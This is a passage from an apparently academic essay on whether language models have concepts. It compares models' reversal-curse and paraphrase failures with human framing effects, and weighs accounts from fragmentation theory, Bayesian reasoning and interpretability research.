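The best-known example of people failing on reworded questions comes from a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and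 a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person read only one version. But if the two groups were alike and each person would have had a settled answer to each version, at least half would have chosen differently depending on the wording. Such differences are called *framing effects*. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples as part of the Many Labs project, and found the effect again at about half its original size.

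Reflection doesn't always remove the effect of wording. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who answered two versions of the same problem within a few minutes still gave conflicting answers. When they noticed the conflict, they were puzzled. They wanted to be consistent, but they still felt drawn to the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other.

Tests on people, like tests on models, need two wordings that really are equivalent. David Mandel argued in 2014 that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean *at least* 400. On that reading, the first wording describes a better outcome than the second, so it is reasonable to choose differently. In his experiments, the effect vanished when the wording said the numbers were exact. Christina Chick and colleagues (2016) removed the ambiguity and still found an effect,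 so the ambiguity is probably only part of the explanation.

Framing effects are good evidence that people can respond differently to two descriptions of one situation while having every concept in both, since nobody thinks these people lacked the concept *die*. But framing effects are a poor match for most paraphrase tests on models, because neither programme was the correct choice. A person who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain is very unlikely to name another city because someone rewords the question. Questions that people are unsure about would be a closer comparison.

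### How similar are the failures?

People's scores on these tests don't fall close to zero, except on tasks that people would hardly attempt. Kahana's students still recalled more than half of the words backwards, while GPT-3 got almost none of its invented celebrities right in reverse. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no ordering effect in people as stark as GPT-3's. The baboons came nearest to it, performing close to chance.

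Some of the difference may come from how people learn. Kahana's students saw both words at once and knew that he might test them in either direction, so they had time to rehearse the pair both ways. A language model can't do this during training, and adding reversed statements to its training text helps it a great deal. People may therefore succeed because they rehearse a pair in both orders, not because they later infer one direction from the other. But people usually show only a small gap between directions even after anticipation learning, which gives practice in just one direction. The stark failure of models after one-way training therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how they learn.

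Some models may differ less from people in ordinary use. On facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5's reverse score was about nine points below its forward score, which is roughly the size of the asymmetries psychologists find in people. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a nine-point gap would be weak evidence that a model or a person lacks a concept.

Reflection sometimes helps both people and models. Someone who can't say at once which letter comes before Q can start from M and run forwards, and thinking cut GPT-5's gap to two points. Neither result proves that a backward link exists. With negation, people given time to judge a sentence are nearly always right, whereas models that answer at once often repeat the answer they should avoid. This comparison favours people, but a fair one would give models the same time and people the same odd questions. Neither reflection in people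 nor thinking in models reliably removes inconsistency across paraphrases.

### The dispute over fair comparison

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers judge models by a double standard. When a person fails a test, psychologists consider causes other than a missing ability, but many researchers immediately conclude that a model that fails lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake *auxiliary oversight*. They suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human, but they object to correcting one bias with another.

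One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at making verbs in these sentences agree with distant subjects. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists practice trials and attention checks as other such differences.

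A related complaint is that critics compare models with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's word for this, *anthropofabulation*, and describes two ways to be consistent. If slips don't count against people's underlying ability, similar slips by models perhaps shouldn't count against theirs. Researchers who do count slips should measure how often people make them under the same conditions.

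Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is dismissing a model's success because the model reached it differently from how a person would. They argue that a network that learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if people use another method, but a table of memorised sums would not be. On this view, a model that answers a reverse question by searching through names shouldn't lose credit just because a person would have answered directly.

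Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that it seems proper to measure models against people, because human thought is the only undisputed case of thought that uses language and models learn from what people write. They accept people as a starting point but not as a definition. In their view, researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for, and then test whether a model has something that serves the same function. That seems right for concepts in general. But if the question is whether a model has *our* concept of a mother, the standard has to include how people use the concept, and it is no longer a bias to require that the model resemble people in this respect.

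There is a stronger reply to the charge of a double standard. We have overwhelming independent evidence that an adult has the concept *mother*, so one failed test should hardly change our minds. We have much less evidence about a model. In terms of Bayes' rule:

odds of having the concept after a failure = odds before × P(fail | has it) / P(fail | lacks it)

Suppose thinkers who have a concept fail a test for it 40 per cent of the time, and thinkers who lack it fail 95 per cent of the time. If we were 99.9 per cent sure that a person had the concept, we would still be about 99.8 per cent sure after they failed. If we were 50 per cent sure that a model had it, we would be only about 30 per cent sure after the same failure. We can therefore consistently draw different conclusions about the person and the model, because we apply the same rule to both.

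This reply requires an estimate of how often a model that has the concept would still fail. Human failure rates may be a bad guide to this, because different things are hard for people and models. Millière and Rathkopf advise looking inside the model for the cause of the failure, and excusing the failure only if the cause is unrelated to the ability in question.

Their advice leads to different conclusions about different failures. In what they call *mechanistic interference*, a network has learned a general solution but another process interferes with it. In one of their examples, a network had learned a method for a type of arithmetic, but memorised answers still interfered with its results. Llama's trouble with "not an amphibian" may well be mechanistic interference. The reversal curse in GPT-3 is not, since the experiments found no suppressed link from the description to the name. But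 by the same advice, the reversal curse is still weak evidence about concepts, because it comes from a missing link between two particular items.

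## What kind of knowledge would fail in this way?

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Daniel Marsh's mother is Ruth Calloway. It can say who Daniel's mother is but not who Ruth's son is, unless someone puts the original sentence in its prompt. There are at least four ways to describe what this model knows:

- It has no concept of a mother, only associations between strings of words.
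- It has the concept *mother* to a degree, and uses it well in some cases and badly in others.
- It has fragmented knowledge, which is available for some questions and not for others.
- It has the ordinary concept *mother* but unreliable access to facts about particular mothers.

Some of these descriptions can be true together. A model could have both a partial concept of *mother* and fragmented knowledge, because whether it has the concept is a separate question from how it stores facts about Ruth.

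### Only associations between words

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models can't learn what words mean, because nothing in their training connects the words to the world. On this view, a model is like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language, where every definition leads only to more words. Titus (2024) argues similarly that the statistics of text explain models' behavior better than meaning does.

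Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on the reversal curse, though the curse may seem to support their view. If the argument is sound, it applies equally to a text-trained model that passes every reversal test. The failures could support a more modest claim about how models process text. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular contents and steps that don't. Going from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" depends on those words, whereas inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are about. A learned link between particular words may run in only one direction. If everything a model has learned about mothers consists of such links, we should expect it to fail to get from Ruth to Daniel.

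This view has more trouble explaining why models succeed when the fact is in the prompt. The best-understood copying mechanism in transformers is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. Suppose the prompt is "Daniel Marsh's mother is Ruth Calloway. Ruth Calloway's son is". The earlier "is" came before "Ruth", so an induction head would promote "Ruth", which is wrong. A model that answers "Daniel" must be doing something else. It could still be using a crude method, such as copying the name that hasn't just been used, so prompts with several families are a better test.

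Millière and Buckner also warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. Knowing what a model was trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill add that text is rich evidence about how concepts relate to one another, and that we understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine exists. Researchers still dispute whether the statistical links in a model amount to the inferential links between concepts.

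### Concepts to a degree

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the most detailed case for partial understanding. They distinguish three levels. At the lowest, a model has *features*, which are directions in its internal activity that respond to one thing under many descriptions. At the middle level, it connects features to form facts, and at the highest, it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

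Their main example of a feature comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found a direction that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output, as a concept should, rather than just accompanying the topic.

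Beckmann and Queloz offer their account of facts to explain how models recall them, but it also helps explain why recall fails. In their simplified picture, a feed-forward layer contains a feature for the bridge and another for being in San Francisco, and one large weight leads from the first to the second. A model built like this would fail to name the bridge from a description of its location unless training had added a second weight leading back. It could fail in this way even if its features for the bridge and the city were intact. On this picture, the reversal curse is a gap in the model's facts rather than its concepts.

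A model that had reached the highest level for family relations would have a rule for getting from any mother to her child. If a model fails to reverse facts from its training, that is some evidence that it lacks such a rule or can't apply it to facts stored in its weights. Beckmann and Queloz expect uneven results like this because they think sophisticated mechanisms operate alongside crude ones in the same model. Millière and Buckner report a similar mixture in logical reasoning, where models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms that their knowledge of the world then overrides.

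This interpretation is weak because a model could have a concept "to a degree" and get almost any score. To make a prediction, its defenders have to say what varies. They could say, for example, that a model with a partial concept of *mother* draws the right inferences for ordinary families but makes more mistakes as names or family structures become less familiar.

### Ordinary concepts and unreliable access

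People who forget a neighbour's name don't lose the concept *neighbour*, and perhaps the same is true of models. Calderon and colleagues' picture of lost keys suggests that models can retain facts they fail to recall. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend a generous view of models' minds in general. They argue that we reliably and literally describe models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. On their view, if we are justified in saying that a model answered, we are also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it.

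Other philosophers think that a model's beliefs would have to be more stable than its answers are. Millière and Buckner report that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that models have internal representations but doubt that these are beliefs, partly because outputs change so much from prompt to prompt. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, logically coherent, detectable in the same way across topics, and used by the model to produce its answers.

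Levinstein and Herrmann tested methods meant to find such states by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect whether phrases like "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" belong together, which would make them call "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" true. The result shows that those classifiers hadn't found a general representation of truth, though the model might still have one.

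Researchers who looked for traces of a stored *reverse* link in fine-tuned models found none, which is a problem for the version of this interpretation that says the link is there but inaccessible. A defender can instead claim that the model stores only the forward fact and has to find it before it can infer the reverse. That is more plausible, but it makes the view hard to tell apart from fragmentation.

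### What is a fragmented mind?

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis illustrates the idea of a fragmented mind with his own former beliefs about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he never used all three at once. One fragment of his beliefs included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Different fragments "came into action in different situations". When he put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran from northeast to southwest.

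On Lewis's account, something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. He was inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows logically from it. But a conclusion that needs premises from two fragments may belong to neither. This fits the small models that learn "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences and can't go directly from A to C.

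Fragmentation fits the reversal curse less well. "Ruth is the mother of Daniel" follows from "Daniel's mother is Ruth" alone, and Lewis points out that an inference from one premise can't mix fragments. Any fragment that includes the forward fact should therefore include the reverse fact. To explain the failure, we have to say that the reverse question doesn't activate that fragment.

Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984) from a different starting point. He represented a state of belief by the set of possible worlds it leaves open, meaning the ways things could be if the beliefs are true. "Daniel's mother is Ruth" and "Ruth is the mother of Daniel" are true in exactly the same worlds, so a single set of worlds can't represent someone who believes one and not the other. It also can't represent someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, but hasn't concluded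 that Q. Stalnaker's solution was to let one person be in several states of belief at once. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts this approach with one that explains such lapses by how a mind processes its representations. A defender of the processing approach could treat the two sentences about Ruth as different representations, and say that getting from one to the other takes processing that a model may not do.

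*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) discusses a case that closely resembles the reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name.

If we say that Jack believes the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, and that people can answer questions about what they believe, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions. If we say that he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an *access table*, which lists what information he can use in each kind of situation. In Jack's table, the information is available in the row where someone gives him the name and asks for the apartment, but not in the row where someone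 gives him the apartment and asks for the name.

This gives a principled way to avoid giving a yes-or-no answer about what a model believes. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a person believes something whenever it is available in at least one row. They suggest that we attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with it. A model that answers forward questions, picks the right name from a list and reverses the fact after thinking might count as believing the fact, while a model that can only finish one memorised sentence probably wouldn't.

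The table can also record conflicting information. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat man without a beard. Calling her confused about the beard doesn't tell us when she will give each answer. A model that gives different names for Ruth's son when the question is reworded is like this witness, whereas a model that can't name him is like Jack.

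In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga turn the idea into a theory of decision. Each situation c has its own set of probabilities, P_c, over the possible worlds w. The value of an action a in that situation is

value of a in c = Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w)

where U(a, w) is how good the result of a would be in world w. A rational agent picks the action with the highest value according to the probabilities for the situation she is in. As her attention moves, other "obvious" information becomes available, and the theory often requires her to pursue trains of thought that make her state of mind more unified. A model that writes "Daniel's mother is Ruth" while thinking does something similar, since it moves a fact from its weights into text that it can read.

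Interest in fragmentation has grown. Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri edited a collection on it, *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), and Elga and Rayo's paper became its first chapter.

An access table doesn't show how a mind stores information. Elga and Rayo say that the rows need not match separate parts of the mind. They compare having information available to having a bookseller who ships quickly, whose customers may not care whether the books come from a warehouse or are printed on demand. The same table could therefore describe a model with two unconnected entries for a fact or a model with one entry that is hard to reach from one direction. We need evidence from inside the model to support the claim that its answers don't come from a single store.

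### Can such a list fit any behaviour?

An obvious worry is that we can always add another row to explain a model's strange behaviour. Aaron Norby makes this objection in *Against fragmentation* (2014), using the example of Magellan, who has inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town. According to the fragmentation view, Magellan acts on a belief when the fragment that contains it is active. Norby finds no account of what makes a fragment active except that the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it. The explanation is then only that Magellan acts on his belief when he is disposed to act on it.

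The weaker requirement that a believer act on a belief in at least *some* situations is too easy to meet. Someone who knows that a man's tooth isn't gold may still act as if it were, by going along with a friend's remark about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep the conversation moving. The problem is worse for language models, which will go along with almost anything in a story or a role-play. If acting on a claim in one situation were enough for belief, a model that wrote a novel in which Paris is the capital of England would believe that it is.

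Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very specific rows would be a "mere listing" of dispositions. They require the rows to be fine enough to capture the behaviour but coarse enough to give a systematic description. How much this requirement constrains the account depends on how many facts share a table. Suppose we ask a model five kinds of question about each of 1,000 facts. If every fact has its own table, we can fit any result by filling in 5,000 entries. But most possible results would contradict a single five-entry table that had to cover all 1,000 facts.

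By this standard, a table for the reversal curse does well. The rule that a fact is available in the order used in training, but not in the other order, covers thousands of invented people and correctly predicts the results for new ones. Tables for paraphrase failures do much worse, because nobody has found a short list of wordings that predicts which answers will change.

Norby also replies, rightly, it seems, that once we know the conditions under which a belief guides behaviour, those conditions explain the behaviour, and talk of fragments adds nothing. The reversal curse occurs because training in one order doesn't create a link in the other. The fragmentation view lets us describe a thinker with one-way links without choosing between "it knows" and "it doesn't know", but it doesn't explain why the links run one way.

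### Five questions about Daniel and Ruth

The four interpretations are easier to compare on a single fact. Suppose that "Daniel Marsh's mother is Ruth Calloway" is the only sentence about either person in the training text, and that Daniel is Ruth's only son. The table shows what each interpretation most naturally predicts.

| Question | Only associations | Concepts to a degree | Fragmented knowledge | Ordinary concepts, unreliable access |
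|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: who is Daniel's mother? | Right | Right | Right | Usually right |
| Reverse: who is Ruth's son? | Wrong, and "Daniel" no likelier than other names | No firm prediction | Wrong, but a weak trace is possible | Often wrong, but "Daniel" likelier than other names |
| Multiple choice: which of these four men is Ruth's son? | Right, by going forwards from each man | Right in easy cases | No firm prediction | Right, because his name is a cue |
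| Reverse question with the forward fact in the prompt | Right only where copying or matching words is enough | Right for familiar names and relations | Right | Right, however unfamiliar the names |
| Reverse question with thinking | Right only if the recalled words match the question | Right in easy cases | Right if the model writes out the forward fact | Right if the model finds the forward fact |

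The forward question doesn't help distinguish the interpretations, and the reverse question provides evidence only against the idea that the model stores the reverse link but can't access it.

A multiple-choice test can't rule out mere associations, because a forward link from "Daniel Marsh" to "Ruth Calloway" is enough to pass it. The fragmentation view makes no firm prediction about the test, because an access table could contain either entry. It would make one if we added that the options supply the starting point for the forward question, but that prediction would depend on the forward link.

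The interpretations differ most when the fact is in the prompt. If models had only associations, they should fail when copying from the prompt no longer works, for instance when it also mentions Ruth's daughter, Daniel's wife and several other mothers and sons. Gemini 1.5 Flash's success with a set of invented celebrities in its prompt counts against that view. Its performance dropped when nonsense words replaced the names. A defender of partial concepts would expect this, while a defender of ordinary concepts would have to attribute it to the length of the prompt. Testing the same nonsense words in a short prompt could show which explanation is right.

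Thinking could also distinguish between the interpretations, but in the best-documented example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's search for a free-diver, matching words would have been enough. A search for Ruth's son would be a better test because it needs a step from *mother* to *son*.

### Features shared across languages

If a model's knowledge were thoroughly fragmented, we would expect it to have separate machinery for the same idea in different languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. The model used many of the same features in all three languages, some for the idea of smallness and others for the idea of an opposite. Language-specific features then helped turn the result into "large", "grand" or "大".

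They also intervened on the shared features. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave synonyms in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave words for "cold". So the model was using these features to work out its answer, and one part of the computation could change while the others stayed the same. This is close to the free recombination that Evans's generality constraint requires, at least for these words.

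To check whether this was typical, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that were active on paragraphs and their translations:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one

If 600 features are active in both versions and 1,000 in at least one, the overlap is 60 per cent. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output, where the model has to deal with particular words. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Overlap therefore seems to increase with scale, though two models are a small sample.

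These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model has a separate concept of smallness for each language. They are weaker evidence about facts like the one about Ruth, because a model could use a single feature for Ruth in every language and still have no link from her to Daniel. "Small" and "large" are also a favourable example. People often call each the opposite of the other, so the training text must contain the pair in both orders.

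The method relies on an approximation that is easier to read than the parts of the model it replaces, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Beckmann and Queloz note that related methods for finding features can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts. Knowledge could look more fragmented than it is if a method splits features, or more unified if the method merges them.

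### Fractured representations

The strongest case for hidden disorder comes from networks that draw pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of producing a network that takes a point's position and returns its colour. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to produce the same pictures.

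The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, many of the same parts produced both sides of the face, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks *fractured*, because they build what should be one thing out of disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should be independent affect each other. The researchers suggest that large models may have the same problem, and that it may harm their ability to generalize and to keep learning.

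If they are right, we should see the damage when we change a model, not when we only question it. Edits to facts in Llama 3 fit this prediction, since those that succeeded in the forward direction almost never changed the reverse answer. Learning about one entity can also damage unrelated facts, which fits the prediction too.

But a network that draws only one skull doesn't benefit from representing symmetry once and reusing it. A language model is trained on millions of passages that mention mothers and has a limited number of parameters, which creates pressure to reuse what it has learned. The Picbreeder networks also developed in an unusual way, because people repeatedly chose the pictures they liked. The experiment shows that a correct output doesn't guarantee orderly internal representations, but it doesn't show how disorderly any language model's representations are.

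Gradient descent can also produce the opposite result. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add angles with rules such as

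cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which hold for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. The general method had started to form while the memorised sums were still in use, and it took over as weight decay removed them. Without a pressure towards simpler solutions, the network didn't make this transition. The artificial families that Kim and colleagues used gave a similar result, because only models with strong enough weight decay learned to reverse facts about parents.

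Whether a network has a rule or a patchwork may depend on how closely one looks. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. This looks like one unified picture of the game, but Millière and Buckner report later work which found that the model seems to assemble the picture from a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, and that it relies on the picture less towards the end of a game. If a model learns such a mixture from a closed game with 64 squares, a language model's knowledge of families and capitals is unlikely to be more uniform.
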